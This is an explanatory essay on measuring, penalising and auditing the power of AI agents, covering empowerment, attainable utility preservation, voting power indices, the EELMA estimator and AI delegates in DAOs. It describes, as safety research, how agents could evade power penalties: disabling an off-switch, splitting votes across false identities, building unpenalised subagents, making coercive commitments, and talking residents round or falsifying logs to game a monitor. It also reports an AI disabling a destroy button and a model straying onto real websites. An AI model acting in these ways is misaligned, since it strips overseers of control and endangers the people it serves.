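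Sampling reduces the number of coalitions to plan for, but not the work of planning for each one. An estimate from 18,400 samples could need 36,800 plans, two for each sample, one with the agent and one without it. With fifteen agents or fewer, it therefore takes less work to plan for every coalition. The planner may also miss a coalition's best plan and make the coalition look weaker than it is. Since an index depends on the difference an agent makes to each coalition, these mistakes can make the agent's power look too small or too large.

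Computing empowerment doesn't require listing coalitions. The work in each round of Shah and colleagues' method grows with the square of the number of agents. For their flock of 125, that is about 15,600 pairs, compared with about 4 × 10³⁷ possible coalitions. But the method needs a model of how the world and the other agents respond, or enough data to learn one, whereas a voting power index needs only the voting rules.

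Empowerment also measures each agent separately. An auditor who wants to know what two AI agents could do together has to calculate their joint empowerment. If she doesn't know which agents might cooperate, she has to consider every possible group, as she would when calculating a voting power index by listing every coalition.

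## Can an AI agent be penalised for gaining power?

A penalty on an agent's power usually takes the form

training reward = task reward − λ × measured power,

where the weight λ sets how much task reward a unit of power costs. Suppose the town's agent earns 10 points for repairing a pump and λ is 4 points per bit. It will take a new credential worth 1 bit if the repair requires it, since 10 − 4 = 6, but not a credential worth 3 bits.

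The designer can penalise either the agent's level of power or only increases above a baseline. A penalty on the level gives the agent a reason to give up power it already has, including the controls it needs to run the pumps. A penalty on increases doesn't penalise the agent for keeping those controls, but someone has to choose the baseline.

Empowerment was an early candidate for the measure. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues considered limiting an agent's side effects by keeping its empowerment low, because agents with more control tend to cause bigger side effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes actions. Listing the same action twice doesn't change channel capacity, but bundling actions can. If "open the valve and start the pump" becomes one command instead of two, the agent can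 reach more states in one step, although it can do nothing new to the town.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for changes in what it could achieve, a method they call *attainable utility preservation*. They designed it for cases where the agent's reward is badly specified. If a factory robot breaks a machine because its reward left out the machine, the designers can correct the reward, but the machine stays broken. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

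The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward is R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the town's agent could collect 10 points under either of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Buying a warehouse would change these figures to 13 and 8. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5, and dividing by 20 gives a scaled penalty of 0.25λ. Averaged over the two goals, as in POWER, the agent's ability rises by only half a point. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction for each goal separately, even when they nearly cancel out.

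The penalty needs to cover increases as well as decreases. Suppose the agent expects its operators to switch it off. Hiding from them would *raise* its auxiliary scores compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would let it hide without penalty.

The baseline, meaning what the agent's effects are compared with, matters just as much. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

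They tested these choices in five small grid worlds:

| Version | Leaves a crate movable | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compares with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
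| Penalises decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learns without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The default was 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough in the crate world. This supports the idea that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others.

The off-switch result depends on the full method's simulation of several steps of inaction after each choice. Without it, the penalty for disabling the switch can be far too small. For example, an agent might have two steps in which to disable the switch, and staying switched on as its only auxiliary goal. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments, disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 250. Doing nothing now makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty would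 then be 1 instead of about 250. The agent had a perfect model of its world for these simulations.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. They used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network that had learned to compress the agent's view into one number. The side-effect score measures how far the agent disturbs green cells that its task reward ignores. The comparison is with an agent trained by the same standard algorithm without a penalty:

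| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These agents were tested on the same levels they were trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. The agent's behaviour was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, which had a default maximum of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

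Disturbing green cells is a side effect rather than a gain in power, so SafeLife offers little evidence about whether the penalty would stop an agent from accumulating power. Turner wrote in 2022 that the thesis containing this work presented no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary rewards with overseers' scores, and raises or lowers λ as failures occur.

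### Teams that limit each other's power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise power in teams. They worry that an efficient team may rely so heavily on each member that one failure ruins everything. They define agent j's power over agent i as the damage j could do in a single step:

power of j over i = i's expected reward if j acts as usual − i's expected reward if j takes the action worst for i, then acts as usual again.

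Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, summed over time. In a team of more than two, it averages that power across its teammates.

In one of their examples, two players each earn 3 points if both choose X, but either could switch to Z and leave the other with nothing. Choosing Y guarantees 2 points. X is therefore worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so a player prefers Y when λ exceeds 1/3.

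Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games, doesn't apply directly here because each player's payoff now depends on what others *could* have done. Li and Dennis get around this by treating the penalty as a risk. In a one-step game, a penalty of λ times the other player's power has the same effect as facing a saboteur with probability λ. X then gives 3 with probability 1 − λ and 0 with probability λ, which again averages 3 − 3λ. They extend the argument to longer games by working backwards from the last step, and conclude that an equilibrium exists for any λ. However, this construction shows only that no agent gains by changing what it does in one state. Their definition is stricter because it requires the best plan from every state at once, and a plan that looks best from an early state may not look best later.

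The saboteur can also be used in training. *Sample Based Power Regularization* makes a teammate act as a saboteur at each step with probability λ. *Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation* instead calculates the possible damage at every step and subtracts λ times it from the reward. This gives a steadier signal but requires a simulator that can go back and try the other action.

The main tests use a cooking game. Two cooks can share a central pot or use private pots that are further away. An assembly line makes seven soups and two private pots make eight. If one cook uses the central pot and the other a private one, they make nine, but the second cook can then spoil the first one's soup with a wrong ingredient. In a more dangerous version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that costs 100,000 points. The results below are averages over five runs:

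| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | No penalty | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| | Random saboteur | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| | Calculated penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, λ = 0.0001 | No penalty | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| | Random saboteur | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| | Calculated penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, the calculated penalty cut the cooks' power over each other by about 60% and their reward by 10%. In the explosive kitchen, it was the only method that reliably avoided the danger. The saboteur acted in one step out of 10,000, or about once in 95 episodes, too rarely for the cooks to learn from.

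These results show that agents can learn to give up some efficiency to spread power more evenly. But each agent limits other agents' power over *itself*, which would be a dangerous goal for an AI under human supervision. An operator with an off-switch can greatly reduce the AI's reward in one step, so the AI could lower its penalty by disabling the switch. To restrain the AI, the designer would have to reverse the measure and penalise the AI for the harm it could do to people. That requires knowing what counts as harm, and a one-step measure would also miss sabotage that takes several steps.

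### Voting indices as targets

The town could instead penalise its agent for voting power. A member's normalised Banzhaf index can rise when the member gives a vote away, so a penalty on that index could reward the agent for taking a vote from someone else. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index avoid this, because neither can fall when a member takes votes from another.

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure has a different weakness as the basis for a penalty. Raising the nine-seat council's threshold from five votes to seven more than halves the measure for an AI with three seats, but it also gives the AI a veto. An AI penalised on this measure would therefore have a reason to argue for the higher threshold in its briefing papers. The designer could prevent this by adding a separate penalty on Coleman's power to prevent action, which rises when the AI gains the veto.

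An agent can also split its votes among several identities. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives bounds on how much this can change a player's power index. The paper considers players who invent extra members to raise their index because it determines their pay. An AI penalised for gaining power would benefit from a lower index, so the relevant bounds are those on how far splitting can lower a player's index.

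If a member of an n-member council splits into two identities, their combined Shapley-Shubik index is at least 2/(n + 1) times the original, and in some councils it equals this bound. Their combined normalised Banzhaf index is at least 1/n times the original. Neither combined index can be more than twice the original.

In one hypothetical council, an AI has 200 votes and 99 people have one each. A proposal needs 150 votes, so the AI decides everything. The AI then splits into two identities with 100 votes each. In another council, nine members, including the AI, have two votes each. A proposal needs 17 of the 18 votes, so every member has a veto. The AI then splits its two votes between two identities.

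| Combined score of the AI's identities | Dictator, before → after | Veto holder, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 1 → 0.20 | 0.111 → 0.077 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1 → 0.50 | 0.111 → 0.022 |
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 1 → 1 | 0.0039 → 0.0039 |

In both councils, the AI can do exactly what it could before, because it still controls every vote it had. Only the Penrose-Banzhaf total stays the same. The proof by Aziz and colleagues implies this holds for every split in two, because the number of pivotal positions and the number of coalitions both double. It needn't hold for a split in three. On the nine-seat council, an AI with a bloc of three has a measure of 0.781, while three single seats add up to 0.820.

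The designer can compute these totals only if she knows which identities belong together. Otherwise, she sees two members of the first council with a measure of 0.5 each, and no dictator. If she does know, she can treat the identities as a bloc, which removes the incentive to split under any of the three indices. Aziz and colleagues warn that such splitting is virtually impossible to detect where members can join anonymously, as on the internet.

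They also proved that deciding whether any split would raise a member's index is NP-hard. This hardness does little to stop a penalised AI from splitting its votes, since the problem is easy when the numbers of votes are modest, and the AI wants a split that lowers its index. If a council uses the index to divide money, the concern is instead that members will split to raise their index. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that even if several large members split at once, their total Shapley-Shubik index can't exceed twice their share of the votes, while no such limit exists for the normalised Banzhaf index.

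### Low scores for powerful agents

An agent penalised for its own empowerment, or for what it could achieve, can build another agent to hold the power. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* gives an example in which this defeats attainable utility preservation. A robot's goal is to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way would give it the permanent ability to teleport, which would make it very powerful in this small world. The penalty works at first, and the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay two steps from the nearest alcove.

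But the robot can also assemble a second robot from materials nearby. While doing so, it stays two steps from an alcove, so its own prospects don't change and it incurs no penalty. It then stands still for ever, again without penalty, while the second robot, which isn't subject to the penalty, walks into an alcove and teleports to the button.

Armstrong generalises the trick. The first agent designs its successor to dismantle itself if the first agent starts pursuing one of the auxiliary goals on the next turn. The penalty is calculated as if the first agent will do so, so the successor seems to make no difference and creating it incurs no penalty. The first agent then does nothing on that turn, which leaves the successor free to act as it likes from then on. The difficulty is that the first agent has to finish building the successor without triggering the penalty along the way. Armstrong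 shows that this is possible in some worlds and argues that a superintelligent agent could do it in most.

The obvious reply is to penalise the agent for the joint empowerment of itself and everything it has built. This would cover the second robot, but only if someone recognises that the first robot built it. Armstrong regards detecting such subagents as a separate hard problem. It is the same problem as linking false identities on a council, but harder, because a subagent may be a script, a contract or a person following instructions.

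An agent can also get around the penalty by making a binding commitment. Suppose the town's agent programs a valve to cut off a street whenever the council rejects its budget, and then destroys its password. The agent can no longer control the valve, so its empowerment over the water is zero, but the councillors now face a threat they can't remove by negotiating with it. If the designer penalises only increases in power, the agent isn't penalised for destroying the password. Attainable utility preservation does better because it penalises decreases as well as increases in the agent's ability to achieve various goals, and losing access to the valve changes that ability for many of them. A more direct remedy is to measure how the commitment changes the councillors' options.

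A penalty on empowerment over one step misses the key to the locked room, because the key adds options only over a longer horizon. Lengthening the horizon fixes this, but it can also count power before the agent has taken it. For example, if an AI could fetch a deployment credential at any time, a long horizon already counts the credential, so taking it produces no rise to penalise. The designer can check several horizons at once, using a short one to detect when the agent takes the credential and a long one to detect investments that pay off later. An agent that plans beyond the longest horizon can still avoid the penalty by making investments that pay off only after that horizon ends.

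### Rewarding an AI for people's power

Most of these tricks work because the designer measures the AI's power instead of people's. An AI that hands its power to a successor or uses a valve to threaten a council can lower its own score while people lose control. The alternative is to measure people's power and give the AI a reason to protect it.

Heitzig and Potham build such an objective from attainment power. If I(h) is person h's attainment power, they define the present power of a whole population as

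P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(h)), summed over all people h,

where ξ > 0 sets how much the measure favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1 and two people:

| Attainment power of each | Sum | Aggregate P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |
| 10 bits and 1 bit | 11 bits | 0.997 |

In the last row, eight extra bits for one person don't quite make up for the other's loss of a single bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if one person falls from 1 bit to none, no gain to k others who started with 1 bit each can compensate, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 2, this holds for up to three others.

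They then combine P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−η P(u)))^ρ], summed over the steps u from now on,

where E is the average over possible futures, γ discounts later steps, η penalises swings over time and ρ penalises uncertainty. An AI following this objective favours actions with a higher L but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham leave it some randomness because its model of the world, and the measure itself, will contain mistakes that full maximisation would exploit.

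Aggregate power, P, falls whenever the AI counts another person, because each person adds a positive term to the sum in the formula. For example, P is 1 for one person with 1 bit and 0 for two such people. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human, and this looks like one of them.

### What such an AI would do

The predictions about how this AI would behave rest on very different kinds of support:

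| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited menu | Proved for one person who makes random errors |
| Asks for confirmation | Formula proved for one person and an AI that ignores later steps, general pattern found numerically |
| Makes binding commitments | Proved for one perfectly rational person and an AI that always takes the best action |
| Accepts a pause but resists destruction | Derived in a toy model with approximations and a simulation |
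| Follows social norms, shares resources evenly | Conjectured |
| Gains more power than people do, or misleads them about one another | Conjectured |

The menu result follows from people sometimes choosing the wrong option. If a person is b times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option, the best number of options is about (b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is the exponent in attainment power. With b = 9 and the suggested ζ = 2, the best number is eight. An AI maximising the person's empowerment would keep adding options beyond that. The best number depends on the exponent, though, and grows without bound as ζ approaches 1.

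The same concern leads the AI to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the AI to do A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The AI therefore asks only once, since further questions take time and give the person more chances to make a mistake.

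Binding commitments are desirable in an AI that wants people to reach their goals, although they help a penalised agent evade its penalty. People can plan better if they know how the AI will respond to an order, so such an AI will promise to respond in a certain way and make the promise impossible to break. The proof assumes that the person understands the whole commitment, which would be unrealistic for a complicated policy.

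In the model of shutdown, the AI controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. A working button gives the person another choice, which adds to their power. But the AI can't help with anything else while it is paused, or ever again once it is destroyed. The AI usually enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. It will disable the pause button too if it expects people to use it often, or if they lose a lot of power while it is paused.

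In the simulation by Heitzig and Potham, the person has 100 bits of power while the AI runs and 90 while it is paused, not counting the buttons. The AI then keeps the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. That figure comes from raising the number of bits to a power, whereas the objective defined in the paper raises 2 to a multiple of the number of bits. With the objective as defined and ξη = 1, the threshold is about 1 in (2ᵈ − 1), where d is the number of bits people lose during a pause, so it falls as people rely more on the AI. It is 1 in 3 for a loss of 2 bits and about 1 in 1,000 for the simulation's loss of 10.

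Heitzig and Potham say such resistance isn't clearly undesirable, because the AI resists only when doing so increases people's power by its own measure. But people may want to destroy an AI because its measure or model is wrong, and an AI with that fault would still calculate that it should disable the button.

Some of the conjectures are uncomfortable. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, so that they cooperate when accurate beliefs would lead them into a bad outcome. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, since L does not include the AI's own power. For example, it could do research and share all its findings, but be the only one able to understand some of them. Heitzig and Potham question whether this is a problem if people's power grows as well.

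An AI's power would become a problem if the AI later malfunctioned. One proposal is to make the AI plan as if, at each step, there were a small probability that it would break down or turn into an agent that minimises human power. It then has a reason not to make people depend on it, because it might break down, and a reason to limit its own power, because a corrupted version could use that power against them.

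## Can an auditor measure the power of a deployed AI system?

An auditor can measure parts of it, but each measure needs different evidence. The town's auditor might have the council's rules, a list of the agent's access rights and a year of logs. She would need the following:

| Measure | What she needs | What is hardest to get |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | The decision rule, and who controls each vote or permission | Links between accounts with the same hidden owner |
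| Actual chance of deciding a vote | The same, plus records of how the others voted together | Enough votes on comparable questions |
| Effective empowerment | Logs of actions and of the states before and after them | Runs in which the agent had varied goals |
| Potential empowerment | A simulator, or permission to experiment on the real system | A simulator that covers actions the agent has never tried |
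| Attainment power | A list of goals and a model of how the agent would pursue each | Honest effort from the agent when she tests it |
| Satisfaction floor | The goal behind each logged task, and which goals came about | Accurate labels |

The satisfaction floor is the figure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for monitoring the power that users keep.

### Rules, logs and simulators

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the easiest one to start with, and it doesn't require a council. The auditor can read an approval rule, such as the one for deploying software, from a system's settings.

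Knowing who sits on a board may not be enough for an auditor to measure an AI system's voting power. The AI system SKAI is one of eight members of the Samruk-Kazyna board. If each member has one vote and a proposal needs five, SKAI's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 35/128, or 0.273. If a proposal needs six, it is 0.164. For a more accurate measure, an auditor would need to know the board's actual voting rule, including any casting vote, and how often the other seven members split.

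Logs have a different weakness, because a common cause such as rain can make the agent seem to influence events it doesn't affect. In a simulator, the auditor could avoid this by starting the pumps at random.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Agents built on language models raise a further problem, because they read and write text, and the same state of the world can appear in many wordings. If an auditor counts each wording as a separate state, she gets the wrong answer. Song and colleagues developed a method called EELMA to deal with this. It has four steps:

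1. Record many runs. From each, take what the agent saw, what it did, and what it saw a random number of steps later.
2. Use a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state end up close together.
3. Train one network to score how well the later text fits the earlier text alone, and another to score how well it fits the earlier text and the action together.
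4. Subtract the first score from the second, and average over the runs.

The difference estimates how much information the action gives about what comes later. For example, suppose a quarter of all runs that reach a login page later reach the administration panel, but every run in which the agent types the right password reaches it. Typing the password then scores log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits for that outcome.

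This is effective empowerment, so an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation scores zero, however much damage it does. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents many different goals. An auditor who has logs of an agent pursuing one fixed goal will find much less variation, and may conclude that a consistent agent has hardly any influence.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They then had a language model reword the descriptions of each state. After this change, simple counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

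The score depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. An auditor has to test the agent with the prompts, memory and tools it uses in deployment, because testing the underlying model alone could give a score that is far too low.

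### Does the score track what agents can do?

Song and colleagues hypothesise that effective empowerment indicates general ability, and tested this on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment scores earned more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship.

The evidence is weaker than those correlations suggest, because they compare only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few points. The reward also shrank with every step the agent took. If you count completed tasks instead, the picture changes:

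| Model | Tasks completed, out of 655 | Average empowerment over the four sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0.59 bits |
| o3 | 99 | 0.42 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks was slower than the one that completed the fewest, and it scored no higher. Its slowness should do little to reassure an auditor, though it matters to a customer.

In a second test, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model handled customer-service requests by calling software tools. For airline requests, EELMA's scores rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did performance. For retail requests, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the order of the scores reversed. The smaller models kept inventing different invalid tool calls, which produced different error messages. EELMA counted this variation as influence, much as empowerment does with a board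 of useless switches.

An auditor might be more interested in a result that Song and colleagues treat as a distortion than in the correlations. On the practice copy of Reddit, a Qwen model had surprisingly high empowerment for its poor performance. In 43 of 106 runs, it had left the practice site for external pages, mostly the real Reddit. An auditor would certainly want to know this, even though leaving the site didn't help the model with its tasks.

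### Where empowerment jumped

Song and colleagues also looked for the moments when an agent gains access. They changed the shop's administration site so the agent had to find a username and password and log in before doing anything else. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini never logged in.

Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username gives no access by itself. EELMA was given no information that logins mattered, so a monitor like this might detect gains in access that its designers hadn't thought to list.

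EELMA would be only a rough monitor. True empowerment can't be negative, so the −0.094 is an estimation error, and it is more than a third the size of the signal. The auditor also can't tell from a difference between averages how many logins an alarm would catch or how often it would go off for nothing. And the agent's instructions included the address of the page with the passwords, so it was supposed to log in. Even when EELMA indicates that an agent has gained access, somebody still has to decide whether that access was appropriate.

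The method takes little computing once the runs exist. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and for WebArena it added roughly 5% to the cost of collecting the runs. The estimates stabilized with about half the data. Song and colleagues warn that the method doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, so it could miss the briefing papers, which may be the town agent's most important source of power. The agents they tested are also much weaker than current ones, and there appears to be no published follow-up on newer agents or on a deployed one.

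### How often users get what they want

The satisfaction floor approaches the audit from the other side, by asking whether people's goals still make a difference to what happens. Suppose residents can ask the town's agent to send a plumber on any of four days, and each resident gets one visit. The auditor needs two figures from the logs:

- *The success rate, p.* This is the share of requests in which the plumber came on the day the resident asked for.
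- *The chance rate, q.* For each request, she counts how many of the goals on her list came about, whether or not the resident wanted them. She averages this count and divides by the number of goals. Here exactly one of the four possible days comes about each time, so q is 0.25.

If residents choose each day equally often, the floor is

p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

| Success rate | Chance rate | Floor |
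|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 2 bits |
| 90% | 25% | 1.37 bits |
| 50% | 25% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 25% | 0.42 bits |

At 90% success, the first term is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6 = 1.66 and the second is 0.1 × log₂ 0.133 = −0.29, so the total is 1.37 bits. If it fell from 1.37 to 0.21 bits over a year, the auditor would have a warning that residents' requests were making much less difference.

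This needs far less data than most estimates of empowerment. If 900 of 1,000 logged requests succeeded and the chance rate is known, the 95% margin of error on the success rate is about two percentage points. The lower bound on empowerment is then between roughly 1.3 and 1.5 bits.

The correction for chance also handles goals that can be met at the same time, such as water in each of eight streets. If the agent keeps all eight supplied whatever anyone asks for, it would get full marks in a simple satisfaction survey, but the floor is zero because the success rate and the chance rate are both 100%.

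### A monitor, not a reward

The floor is a lower bound on goal revelation (how much an observer can learn from the outcome about what the person wanted), not on power. In the last row of the table, the plumber never comes on the day the resident requested, yet the floor is 0.42 bits, twice its value at 50% success, because an observer can rule out the day of the visit as the requested one. The auditor therefore has to check that the success rate is above chance before she treats a high floor as a good sign.

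As with the swapped wires, a system that consistently fails can score as high as one that succeeds. If there are only two days to choose from, an AI system trained to raise the floor could get a perfect score by doing the opposite of what everyone asked.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more general reason to monitor the floor but not train on it: rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. The town's agent could raise its success rate by talking residents into asking for the day it had already chosen. If it also wrote the logs, it could record that they had asked for that day even if they hadn't. Either would raise the floor without giving residents more say.

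Even a valid lower bound on the agent's power covers only the listed goals and the logged period. It also leaves out what the agent could do but hasn't done, such as cutting off the water.

### Audits of organisations

Part of the power behind an AI agent belongs to whoever builds and runs it. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track power at this level. It follows Dahl in treating power as a relation between two parties, and describes that relation along several dimensions. The *bases* of power are the resources one party has, such as data or money. The *means* are how it uses them, the *scope* is which of the other party's actions it can affect, and the *degree* is how much it affects those actions.

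For example, a technology company's money is a basis of its power over universities. The means are research grants, the scope includes the universities' choice of research topics, and the degree is how far the grants change those choices. The proposal starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government.

The index proposed by Kim and colleagues is so far a framework with no scores. They recommend choosing its indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. The result would depend on expert judgement, unlike a count of pivotal positions, but it could include influence over research or public opinion, which no voting rule records. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* proposes a related index of how far the people an AI system affects can shape its objectives, data,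 safeguards and use. The town's auditor could not use either index to find out that the agent had obtained a new credential last week.

### AI agents that already vote

The best places to audit an AI agent's voting power may be *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), which are online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, usually one vote per token. Software can carry out the result automatically. Members can delegate their votes, and the votes and holdings are often public.

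AI agents have begun to take part in DAO governance. The DAO of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, delegated 7 million of its tokens to a voting pool meant to give more people a voice. The pool, run by a group called Event Horizon, became the DAO's 19th-largest delegate. Event Horizon then announced a move to "agentic governance", in which each voter tells an AI agent, called a consul, broadly what they want, and the consul acts for them.

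Some members objected. Curia, another delegate, voted to reduce the delegation to zero because the DAO had never approved the change from widening participation to using AI agents.

Realms, which makes voting software for DAOs, also publishes instructions for delegating votes to a digital wallet that an AI agent controls. The forum post *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* describes *DeGov Agent*, a delegate that analyses proposals and votes automatically before the deadline. The post lists ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for blockchain addresses, as one place where the agent is already in use.

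Company votes may involve much larger sums. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* cites reports that JPMorgan is replacing outside advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ for votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets. The bank had given few details, so it isn't clear how much of the decision the system would make.

No one appears to have published an audit of any of these systems that uses a voting power index. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI decision-maker on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, but its votes were simulated, so it held no power to measure.

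### Power indices in token votes

The closest thing to such an audit is a study of the tokens themselves. *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applies the Penrose-Banzhaf measure to Project Catalyst, which awards grants on the Cardano blockchain. Members' votes count in proportion to their holdings of the currency. The median holding was 3,604 units and the largest was about 182 million. The researchers' own project won a grant there with 92% of its support from one large holder.

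Even the decision rule was hard to determine. Catalyst funds projects in order of support until the money runs out, so no fixed number of votes guarantees a grant. Zhang and colleagues inferred a threshold of about 7% of the stake from the last projects to get funding. They then simulated groups of 30 to 80 voters, drawing their holdings from a distribution fitted to about 7,050 real voting addresses.

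In these simulations, power was closest to proportional to holdings when the threshold was near half, far above Catalyst's 7%. But the comparison uses the normalised index, so it describes only shares of power. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no way of converting holdings into votes makes power proportional to holdings in every case.

One of their examples shows why an auditor has to know who owns each wallet. Five voters hold 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 tokens, so under simple majority the largest holder decides every vote. If each voter's weight is instead the square root of their holding, the largest holder's Penrose-Banzhaf measure falls from 1 to 0.75. But if that holder splits the 600 tokens equally between two wallets, the wallets' measures add up to 0.875, the same as their measure as a single bloc. An AI agent that can open wallets freely could regain some of the power it loses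 to square-root weighting in the same way.

Researchers more often describe power in DAOs by how concentrated the tokens are. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) counts the smallest number of addresses that together hold more than half the votes. In January 2023, the count for Gas DAO was 12 among token holders but only three among delegates. This count measures how few parties could take control together, but not how often any one of them decides a vote. It also doesn't account for separate owners who usually vote the same way. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) proposes measuring decentralisation in terms of blocs of such owners.

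An auditor of the Arbitrum pool could start more simply by going through past proposals, leaving out the pool's votes, and counting how often the remaining yes and no votes were within 7 million tokens of each other. She would also count proposals that needed the pool to reach the minimum turnout. If the pool could have changed the result in 6 of 100 proposals, its chance of being pivotal would be about 6%, provided the others voted independently of it. They may not have, because Event Horizon publishes its results with a summary of the reasons, which could persuade other delegates.

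She would then have to decide whose power the 6% is. If every consul runs on the same model, much of it may belong to the model's developer, as with the copies on the council. If the consuls faithfully follow different instructions, much of it belongs to the people who give those instructions. The DAO also has some of the power because it can take its tokens back, as Curia voted to do.
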